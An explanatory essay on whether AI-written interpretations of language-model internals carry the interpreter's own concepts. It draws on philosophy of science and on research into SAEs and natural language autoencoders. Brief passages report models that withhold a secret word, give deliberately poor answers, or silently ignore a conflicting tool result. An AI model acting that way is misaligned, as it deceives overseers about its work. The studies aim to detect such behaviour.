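# Theory-Laden Observation When AI Systems Supply the Categories for Interpreting AI

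## How AI systems label the insides of other AI systems

Automated interpretability is the use of one AI model to describe in words what happens inside another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, compute with lists of numbers that people cannot read, and there are far too many of these lists for people to work through. Researchers therefore use a second model, which usually writes a short label for one small part of the first. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such labels, listed one part of a Gemma 2 model, from Google's family of openly released models, as "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote that label from texts on which the part was active. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) then had an AI agent study the same part, and they report in *Automated Interpretability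 and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that the part responds mainly to informal French.

The category "knowledge and understanding" groups some texts together and leaves others out. The Gemma model may group texts that way, or GPT-4o mini, given a lot of French chat about technology, may have written down the sort of theme it would find in any text. The French label is open to the same question, since another AI model proposed it. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when the observer's concepts and assumptions shape it. AI descriptions of AI may be theory-laden in a way that is easy to overlook because the descriptions read so well, and safety researchers already draw conclusions from them. Here, the *target model* is the model under study, and an *interpreter* is any AI model that describes the target model's insides.

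### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. The next layer takes these activations as input, and the last layer turns them into a prediction of the next token. Later layers can use information about the text, such as its language, its topic, or whether a bracket is still open, only if the activations contain it.

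Researchers first tried to interpret networks by looking at individual neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe work from the mid-2010s in which people inspected networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. On the standard account, most neurons are less specific, and a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, which researchers call polysemanticity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents a vast number of concepts by spreading each one over a combination of neurons.

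If concepts are combinations of neurons, someone has to find the combinations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of many thousands. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, who released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, give the standard form. For an activation $x$, an encoder computes a much longer list $f$, and a decoder tries to get $x$ back from it:

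$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

In their version the function $\sigma$ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second counts the nonzero entries of $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. This penalty trains the SAE to describe each activation with few nonzero entries. In Gemma Scope 2, the targets range from 10 to 150 out of 16,000 to a million entries. Each entry corresponds to one column of $W_{dec}$, which is a fixed direction in activation space. That direction is a feature, and the size of the entry is how strongly the feature is active.

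Training gives each feature a number, such as 9004, but no label such as "French". The introduction for lay readers on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". That is a hope about features, and the training formula doesn't guarantee it. The formula rewards compact reconstruction, so people have to inspect the features to find out whether they match anyone's concepts.

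To interpret a feature by hand, a person reads the texts on which it is active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is about mathematics, and one that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is about typos. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, by Kim and colleagues' count, and each feature has dozens of texts to read. Studies that inspect features by hand usually stop at around a hundred. At five minutes a feature, inspecting all 262,144 features of one SAE on one layer would take nearly 22,000 hours, or more than ten years of one person's full-time work.

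### The explain-and-score pipeline

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and grade a label for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders came up with the scoring. OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reports that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or better. OpenAI also conceded that people still wrote better labels than GPT-4, and that some neurons might represent concepts that humans have no words for.

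Others soon extended the method from neurons to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in enough detail to show where the method requires choices.

They first ran their target models over ten million tokens from a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. For one SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the features were never active on this sample, and 30 percent were active at most 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent were never active. The choice of corpus therefore determines which features can get a label and how much evidence supports each label.

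For each feature, they then picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and noted how strongly. Labels based only on the excerpts with the strongest activity were clear and specific but did not fit the feature's weaker activity. Sampling evenly from every level of activity made some labels too broad to mean much. Neither method can capture a feature that responds to something spread over a whole page, because 32 tokens are too few to show it.

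The excerpts went to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which served as the explainer, the kind of interpreter that reads example texts on which a feature is active and writes a label. One feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer labeled it "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these words often indicate a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labeling a million features this way at $200.

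The last step is to test the label. A scorer, another model or sometimes the same one, gets the label and a new set of texts. It uses the label to predict the feature's activity on those texts without seeing the actual activity.

Bills and colleagues used *simulation scoring*. The scorer predicts, for every token in a text, how strongly the feature should be active. If $s_t$ is the predicted strength at token $t$, $a_t$ is the real one, and bars mark averages, the score is the ordinary correlation between the two:

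$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The usual test set mixes texts that activate the feature most with random texts, because scoring hundreds of examples for every feature this way would cost too much.

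Paulo and colleagues prefer simpler tests, among them *detection scoring*. The scorer reads a whole text and answers yes or no: is the feature active somewhere in it? Given the label about movement and return, it should say yes to a sentence about a retreating army and no to a list of frozen foods. Their reasoning is that a feature is inactive on almost everything (by their figure, active texts make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant ones), so a good label should above all tell the two groups apart. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando sum up the answers in a single number, the F1 score. With precision $P$, the share of the scorer's yes answers that are right, and recall $R$, the share of the active texts that it finds,

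$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Detection is the more forgiving test, because the scorer need not find the token responsible.

Both scores measure how well a label predicts a feature's activity. Any category that correlates closely enough with that activity will score well, whether or not it plays a part in the target model's computation. OpenAI said in 2023 that the labels describe a correlation and could do very badly on unfamiliar text. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns.

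By late 2026 the pipeline is routine. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical version, in which one language model writes a label of 10 to 20 tokens and then validates it by simulation. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement "self-referential". To address this, they apply three explainers and three scores to the same 16,384 features and send the doubtful ones to a person. They treat agreement among explainers as a sign of reliability, but acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias. They also note that a low score may mean either that the label is poor or that the SAE produced a feature with no coherent pattern to label.

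### Agents that test their own labels

The pipeline Paulo and colleagues describe makes one attempt at each label. Several groups have since built agents that propose a label, test it on texts that could prove it wrong, and revise it.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent is the one that replaced the label "knowledge and understanding" with one about French. For each candidate label, it writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve matched texts that should not, runs them all through the target model, and measures the feature's activity. It then computes seven scores, looks at the worst ones, and rewrites the label, for up to four rounds. With the original label, the feature's activity did not differ between the two groups of texts. With the best French label, it differed by about two and a half standard deviations. But when the agent tested a later revision with almost the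 same wording, the feature was slightly more active on the texts that should not have activated it, so a single test of this size is noisy.

The overall results also need careful reading, because each original label competed against up to four revisions. A revised label ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet, but picking at random among five labels would put a revision first 80 percent of the time. The French case is better evidence than these averages because the highly active texts are available to read.

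Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that does not need a ready-made corpus. It inserts words from the model's vocabulary into short templates and checks which ones activate the feature. It also tests the feature's effect on output by artificially increasing its strength and checking which words the target model becomes more likely to produce. Their running example is a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and, when strengthened, makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". The label "cat" fits the feature's input, while "cute" fits its output. Among features for which the agent had reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions differed in meaning in 70.7 percent of cases. A standard explainer reads only the texts that activate a feature, so it would label this one a cat feature, even though nobody decided that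 the input should determine the label.

### Verbalizers

An explainer reads texts with some of the tokens marked and never receives an activation. A verbalizer receives the activation directly and describes it in words, so it doesn't need an SAE or a collection of example texts, and each activation gets its own description.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about a target model's activations. The prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. At the placeholders, the researchers scale the target model's activations to match the size of the verbalizer's own and add them. The verbalizer learned to answer from about a million training examples with known answers. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it.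 The verbalizer named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

The user's question already contains a category, though. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the verbalizer can guess a plausible answer from the question, and that this kind of training works only when researchers know what the activation contains. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses neither a question nor known answers.

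### The natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) combines a verbalizer, which describes an activation in text, with a reconstructor, a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The idea is that if the reconstructor succeeds, the text must have captured what was in the activation.

The researchers take an activation from layer $l$ of the target model and rescale it to length one, which gives $h$. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with $h$ (multiplied by a constant) replacing one token's input in the middle of the prompt. It writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after layer $l$. It reads $z$ inside its own fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into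 $\hat{h}$, a guess at $h$. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the map is included because the cut-off copy's state after reading a description differs from the target model's state after reading the original text.

Training makes the average squared error between the activation and the guess as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

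Here $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor, so that $AR(z)$ is $\hat{h}$. The first average runs over activations from a large body of text, and the second over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each of them. To put the error on a readable scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

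The denominator is the squared error from ignoring the text and always guessing the mean. A reconstruction that does no better than this has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.7 means that using the text removes 70 percent of that error, not that 70 percent of the sentences are true.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as input and activations as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, each receives a reward equal to minus the squared error of its reconstruction, and training makes higher-reward descriptions more likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with eight descriptions per activation and 500 rounds of training. Larger models require more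 compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

The loss does not reward English or even intelligible text, so a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor would work just as well. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the verbalizer and reconstructor were first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, under a prompt that asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in a text. This alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty helped keep the descriptions readable, and they retained the style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, through the end of training.

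An SAE first defines its features with a formula that uses no words, and someone labels them afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an NLA as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English. Researchers can therefore discard a bad SAE label and keep the feature, but if they discard an NLA's description, only the activation itself remains.

NLAs have nonetheless led to findings that have been confirmed. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the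 original language. These examples confirmed the suspicion without relying on an interpreter's vocabulary.

### Evidence, words and checks

The question of whose category a label expresses has three parts: who chooses the evidence, who supplies the words, and who checks the result. The answers differ between methods.

| Method | Who chooses the evidence | Who supplies the words | Who checks the result |
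|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-and-score pipeline | Researchers, through the corpus and the way they sample it | The explainer | The scorer, sometimes the same model as the explainer |
| Agents that test labels | Largely the agent, which writes or probes for its own test texts | The agent | The target model's measured activity, along with AI graders |
| Activation oracles | Researchers, who pick the activations | The researcher's question first, then the verbalizer | Known answers, where there are any |
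| Natural language autoencoders | Researchers, who pick the layer and the token | The verbalizer, after a start on Claude's summaries | The reconstructor, which began as a copy of the same target model |

The "knowledge and understanding" label shows why it helps to ask these questions separately. The evidence was fine, since the texts on which the feature was most active contained the French. GPT-4o mini left the French out when it wrote the label, so a bigger corpus would probably have changed nothing. The label still nearly passed the check. It earned a detection score of 0.89 in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's tests, which is what a scorer gets on five active and five inactive texts if it misses one active text.

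## The view that labels carry the interpreter's concepts

On one view, any interpreter sorts the target model's activity into categories the interpreter already has, and the target model never supplies its own. GPT-4o mini, for instance, was shown French chat and wrote a label about knowledge and technology. A better explainer would avoid this apparent mistake, but on this view it would only make the underlying problem harder to notice.

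The case for this view rests on an argument that philosophers first made about human scientists.

### Duhem, Hanson and Kuhn

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, first published in 1906, the French physicist Duhem compares a physiologist with a physicist. A physiologist who cuts the front root of a spinal nerve can set aside the theory of nerves and report which movements stop. A physicist can't do this, because "without theory it is impossible to regulate a single instrument" or to interpret its readings. Even a thermometer reading means something only to a person who accepts a theory of temperature.

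Duhem concluded that a failed prediction shows that some part of a theoretical system is wrong, but not which part. Newton's system, which treated light as tiny projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem thought physicists could still have kept the projectiles if they had cared enough to change the assumptions around them. A label's low score is ambiguous in the same way. Kim and colleagues noted that it may come from a bad label or from an SAE feature with no coherent pattern, and the scorer could also be wrong.

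The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson extended the argument from instruments to eyesight. In *Patterns of Discovery* (Hanson, 1965; first published in 1958), he imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn. Tycho believes that the sun circles the earth, and Kepler believes that the earth turns. The same light reaches both men, and both could draw the same bright disc above the horizon, but Hanson argues that they see different things. Tycho sees the sun begin its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun.

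Hanson rejects the natural reply that both men have the same data and interpret it differently. He uses a line drawing of a cube that flips between a view from above and a view from below. People who see it flip just see one cube and then the other, without first taking in the lines and then working out an interpretation. Another drawing looks like a bird among birds and like an antelope among antelopes. Hanson asks whether people who had only ever seen birds could see the antelope.

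Kuhn (1962), in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, applied the idea to whole scientific communities. A community's paradigm is, roughly, the theory, methods and model examples in which it trains its members. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where Uranus must have been. William Herschel, using a better telescope, noticed that the object showed a disc and moved, so he announced that it was a comet. Months later, another astronomer suggested that it was a planet; until then, the categories available for such an object had been star and comet.

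Kuhn also describes an experiment with trick playing cards, such as a black five of hearts. People saw only normal cards until experience had given them the extra categories. The experimenter knew which card it was and could tell them they were wrong. Kuhn points out that working scientists have nobody in that position and can appeal only to what they see with their eyes and instruments. He therefore concedes that psychological experiments can suggest, but not prove, that careful scientific observation works the same way. Interpretability researchers are usually in the scientists' position. They know the right answer for a feature only in special cases, such as when they have trained a secret into the target model themselves.

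### What carries over to a language model

None of these three philosophers was writing about AI, so any conclusion about interpreters is an extrapolation from their arguments. The scope of that extrapolation depends on whether theory is supposed to affect perception itself, the meaning of the terms in a report, or measurement.

Hanson's account of perception excludes machines, because he held that seeing is an experience and that "robots and electric eyes are blind" however well they react to light. But *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, Ishida and Tsugita's study of a 1980s debate between the philosophers Paul Churchland and Jerry Fodor, separates perceptual experience from perceptual judgment. Even if an explainer has no experiences, it makes judgments about what a set of texts has in common, and its training could shape those judgments.

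Training could also shape a judgment in two ways that call for different remedies. Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, restate Hanson's thesis in terms of Bayesian models and reject the slogan "theory = prior". A prior makes some hypotheses more likely before the evidence, and enough evidence can usually overcome it. They treat a theory as a constraint on which models are admissible. Their subject is human observation, but the distinction is useful for explainers. If GPT-4o mini merely leans toward topics over languages, more French examples should correct the label, but more examples won't help if a feature tracks something for which the explainer has no category, just as more drawings of antelopes might not help someone who knows only birds.

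The idea that theory affects the meaning of observations applies readily to labels, because the words in a label carry assumptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. At the answer token, the NLA's description referred to deception, a word that ordinarily implies an intention to mislead. Since no such reference appeared at earlier tokens, the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance, but it did not settle whether "deception" was the right word for what happened next.

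The argument is strongest for measurement, because there it requires no claims about machine minds. A researcher reads the number an SAE computes as the strength of a feature. That reading makes sense only if the target model represents things as directions, if the SAE has found the right ones, and if the sample of text was varied enough to show what they respond to. Duhem wrote that stating an experimental result implies "an act of faith in a whole group of theories". In an explain-and-score pipeline, one of those theories is that a language model can recognize what the texts that activate a feature have in common.

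### The theory inside a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, directly apply theory-ladenness to neural networks. They argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and on what the interpreter wants to do, since someone who needs a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants a rough way to steer the model. They reject what they call the Theory-Free Ideal, the hope that with enough data researchers could understand a network purely on its own terms.

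Their main example is the SAE, which looks like the most neutral part of the pipeline because nobody tells it which concepts to find. A little algebra shows why it still needs assumptions. An SAE rebuilds an activation as $W_{dec}f$ plus an offset. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_{dec}\,f = (W_{dec}R^{-1})(R f)$$

so a different set of directions, $W_{dec}R^{-1}$, with different strengths, $Rf$, gives exactly the same reconstruction. If accurate reconstruction were the only aim, nothing in the data would favor one set of directions over the other. Something else has to choose, and in an SAE it is the penalty on active features. Anyone who uses the penalty is assuming that the network really does use few concepts at a time. Anyone who uses this decoder is also assuming that concepts add together as directions, which is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean when they say that SAEs assume sparse,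 linear features.

Proponents of this view also see an assumption in the choice of SAE design. Some designs, like that of Gemma Scope 2, set weak features to zero, and others keep only a fixed number of the strongest. Both make sense if features are rarely important when they are weak. If the target model relies on a faint signal, the SAE may remove it before an explainer reads any texts.

The linear assumption can also fail. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) mentions "onion" representations, in which the size of the activation carries information that its direction does not. An SAE has no natural way to represent such a concept.

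Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a human interpreter in mind, and they don't see the use of human concepts as a flaw. People need to understand the explanation, so it should suit the concepts they have. This defense is weaker when the interpreter is an AI, though their argument doesn't cover that case. GPT-4o mini doesn't need to understand the feature for its own purposes. If its categories differ from the reader's, the reader gets a label in familiar words with no sign of the difference.

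They also do not conclude that all explanations are equally good. They hold that a trained network contains its own internal explanation of what it does, in the form of computations over representations, and that an outside explanation can match those steps more or less closely. A description that depends on theory can therefore still be correct. Kepler's view of the dawn depended on theory as much as Tycho's did, and Kepler was right that the earth turns. Showing that a category is imported, meaning that it comes from the interpreter and not from the target model, requires evidence that the label depends on the interpreter's concepts and that a different choice would have given a different label. Evidence of the second kind can be sought at several points in the pipeline.

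### The texts

The classic example involves human readers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it was most active for historical events that opened with a date, and on sentences from novels, for characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who had used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

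This neuron was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The result of their control experiment is more worrying. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the most active sentences for a neuron, the most active for a random direction, or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 14 percent of the random draws. They also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which nobody had any reason to think meaningful.

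Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten sentences along almost any direction tend to be neighbors that resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also fills its own region of activation space, so a new collection brings new neighbors. The annotators also contributed to the effect, with one reporting 40 patterns in 25 directions and another reporting 23 patterns in 40 directions.

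The sentences did contain songs and dates, so nobody invented these categories. But any ten sentences share many properties, and an observer has to pick one. Even for the Quora questions, the researchers couldn't tell whether the pattern was song titles or the questions' very particular phrasing. When a collection is narrow, several categories fit every example equally well, so the observer's choice feels obvious.

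The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. This held for 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs they tested in any single collection of texts, but it held in all four collections for only 1.9 percent. BERT therefore has some directions with a stable meaning, though far fewer than the results from any one collection would suggest.

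Later work may be less exposed to the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one specific next word should behave more consistently than the neurons in the BERT study. Its examples also come from the Pile, a varied corpus built from many smaller ones, and each neuron's top examples span at least two of these. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that is most active in only one kind of text. Researchers could separately measure how much the choice of corpus changes the scores of present-day labels.

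### Inputs and outputs

Showing an explainer only the texts that activate a feature is based on the theory that a feature is a detector, so knowing what activates it is enough to know what it is. The "cat" and "cute" feature that Liu and colleagues studied is a counterexample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the theory across about 12,000 features and neurons from four models.

They described features by their output in two ways. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the target model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This gives the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most. The second runs the target model on 32 random texts, forces the feature to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the list of tokens. For comparison, they used standard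 labels, which GPT-4o mini had written from texts that activate the feature.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the target model wrote text with the feature turned up, and then with each of two random features turned up instead. GPT-4o mini had to pick the text that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

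Labels based on inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but turning it up made the model write about war. Together, these inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer that saw only the activating texts would probably have labeled the feature as being about business, and that label could have scored well on an input test.

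The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they described different but complementary aspects, in another 23 the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in 13 they had no clear relation. So for more than half of these features, a researcher's choice of what to show the explainer changed the category in the label.

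The same decision can determine whether a feature gets a label at all. Neuronpedia lists some Gemma 2 features as "dead" because no text in its sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and wrote new prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9 percent of those from another part of its layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and a single token, unlike ordinary text, so the result is better evidence that the features can be active than that they do much in normal use.

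A label still depends on the explainer's concepts when the explainer is shown a feature's outputs. GPT-4o mini both wrote all the output-based labels and judged the output test, so a category that comes easily to it had an advantage at both stages. A list of vocabulary tokens is also limited to describing what those tokens can express, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a feature that tracks position in a text may have no word to promote.

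### The prompt

Whoever writes the explainer's instructions also shapes the label. An explainer that has to produce one short phrase will usually do so, even when the feature doesn't stand for a single thing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that their output-based methods are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

The effect is easier to see in verbalizers that answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by 10 percent in either direction. In one test, on models that deliberately give poor answers, the researchers could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or whether the assistant had answered this way "out of ethical concern". In the second wording, the researchers supply the category, and the verbalizer agrees or disagrees with it.

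NLAs are supposed to avoid this because nobody asks them a question about a particular activation, but a prompt shaped how they learned to write descriptions.

### How an NLA learns what to mention

NLA training starts with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which stand in for descriptions of activations because nobody knows what a good description of an activation is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Opus 4.5 write about the truncated text. Opus 4.5 never received the activation. The verbalizer then learned to produce Opus 4.5's words from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from those words.

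The researchers told Opus 4.5 that a language model had to predict what came next in a text, and asked for the four or five features most important to the model rather than a plain summary. They offered ten types of feature as inspiration, including grammatical constraints, style, genre, narrative momentum and expressions of uncertainty. The last feature in the answer had to describe the very end of the text and what it implied. For a passage of Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Opus 4.5 wrote about the formal style of a historical chronicle, the move to the next day's cabinet meeting, and the need to finish the word "Joseon".

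This is a sensible theory of what language models attend to. The researchers and Opus 4.5 supplied it before the verbalizer had described anything. In Duhem's terms, it is the theory that regulates the instrument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and "inevitably introduces unknown biases". To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary text and few chats, because in a chat Opus 4.5 would also have been guessing at the thoughts of an AI assistant. They add that they did not study the matter carefully.

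The summaries kept their style through the rest of training, but that alone is weak evidence about their categories, because content can change while style stays the same. There is good evidence that the content of the descriptions did change, since reconstruction improved a great deal and the descriptions became more useful on tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain. Some of the gains were small, however. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent, so most of what it needed for that test was available from the start.

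The evidence is thinner for a layer between style and content, the kinds of thing that a description mentions. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, the fully trained NLA produced paragraphs on the poem's structure, the informal format, and a familiar type of joke, then a last paragraph on the final token and what should follow it. These are close to the types that the researchers had listed for Opus 4.5, including the required last item. One description can't show how common this is, and the target model may well represent genre and structure, since both help predict the next word. But the resemblance is what one would expect if the starting prompt had supplied the categories, and training gives little reason for them to change. If two ways of dividing up an activation allow equally good reconstruction, they receive the same reward, so the verbalizer can keep the one it learned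 first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. The reconstructor therefore relies on the meaning of the text rather than on a code hidden in its wording. This doesn't show whether the categories were imported, because a French translation keeps the categories of the original, and a description with imported categories would also pass. A more informative test would be to train several NLAs on the same target model, each starting from summaries written to a different theory of what matters in a text, and compare their descriptions of the same activations.

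## The view that the categories are already in the network

If several NLAs trained from different theories all described the same activations in the same categories, a realist about features would have the simple explanation that the categories were already in the target model and each NLA found them.

On this view, a good label names a grouping that the target model uses. For example, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent labeled one Gemma feature as informal French. A model predicting the next word of a French message will do badly unless it keeps track of the language, so it needs something like the category "French" whether or not anyone looks for it. The interpreter only has to find the right word for that category, and it probably can, since it also learned from French text.

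The realist claims that target models have categories of their own and that interpreters usually have words for those categories. Philosophers' work on natural kinds bears mainly on the first claim.

### Quine on similarity

The standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) is that a kind is natural if it matches the structure of the world and doesn't just reflect human interests. Gold is a typical candidate because you can infer the melting point of one sample from that of another. You can infer very little about one thing on my desk from the others, so "things on my desk" is not a natural kind.

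The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how anyone generalizes correctly. In an example that the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind* quotes, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, so it must already treat the ellipse as more like the circle. If everything were equally similar to everything else, no reward could teach it a habit. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints, Quine suggests that natural selection presumably explains why this sense of similarity fits nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed. People's standards of similarity change as they grow up, and science eventually supplies standards based on theory, as when a child who groups whales with fish learns to group them with cows.

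If Quine's argument extends to neural networks, training plays the role of natural selection. It adjusts the network whenever a prediction is poor, so groupings that ignore regularities in the text tend to disappear. The target model would then have its own groupings before any interpreter described it. They might not be the ones a scientist would choose, just as natural selection didn't give people the biologist's category of mammals.

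### Boyd's clusters

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, starts from a problem in John Locke's work. Locke held that nature makes things similar and different, but that people alone sort them into kinds. Suppose every known sample of a substance has had a certain power because of its hidden structure. That is a reason to expect the next sample to have the same power only if members of the category share that structure. If people had drawn the category's borders however they liked, past samples would be no guide.

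The same problem arises for labels. If a label groups texts in a way unrelated to what the target model computes, a feature's activity on forty of those texts doesn't help predict its activity on another.

Boyd concludes that a category has to fit the causal structure of the world to the extent that people use it to predict or explain. "Gene" has to fit closely, and "fish fork" hardly at all. "Legally married in New York State" falls somewhere in between, because the legal definition combines the psychological notion of consent with fairly arbitrary rules about who counts as clergy.

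He also doesn't require kinds to have strict definitions. On his account, a kind can be a cluster of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that keep them together. He calls this a *homeostatic property cluster*, and biological species are his main example. Members of a species share many traits, though not perfectly, and interbreeding helps keep the traits together. Some populations will fall between two species because new species evolve through intermediate forms. A definition that ruled out such cases would be more precise but would misrepresent evolution.

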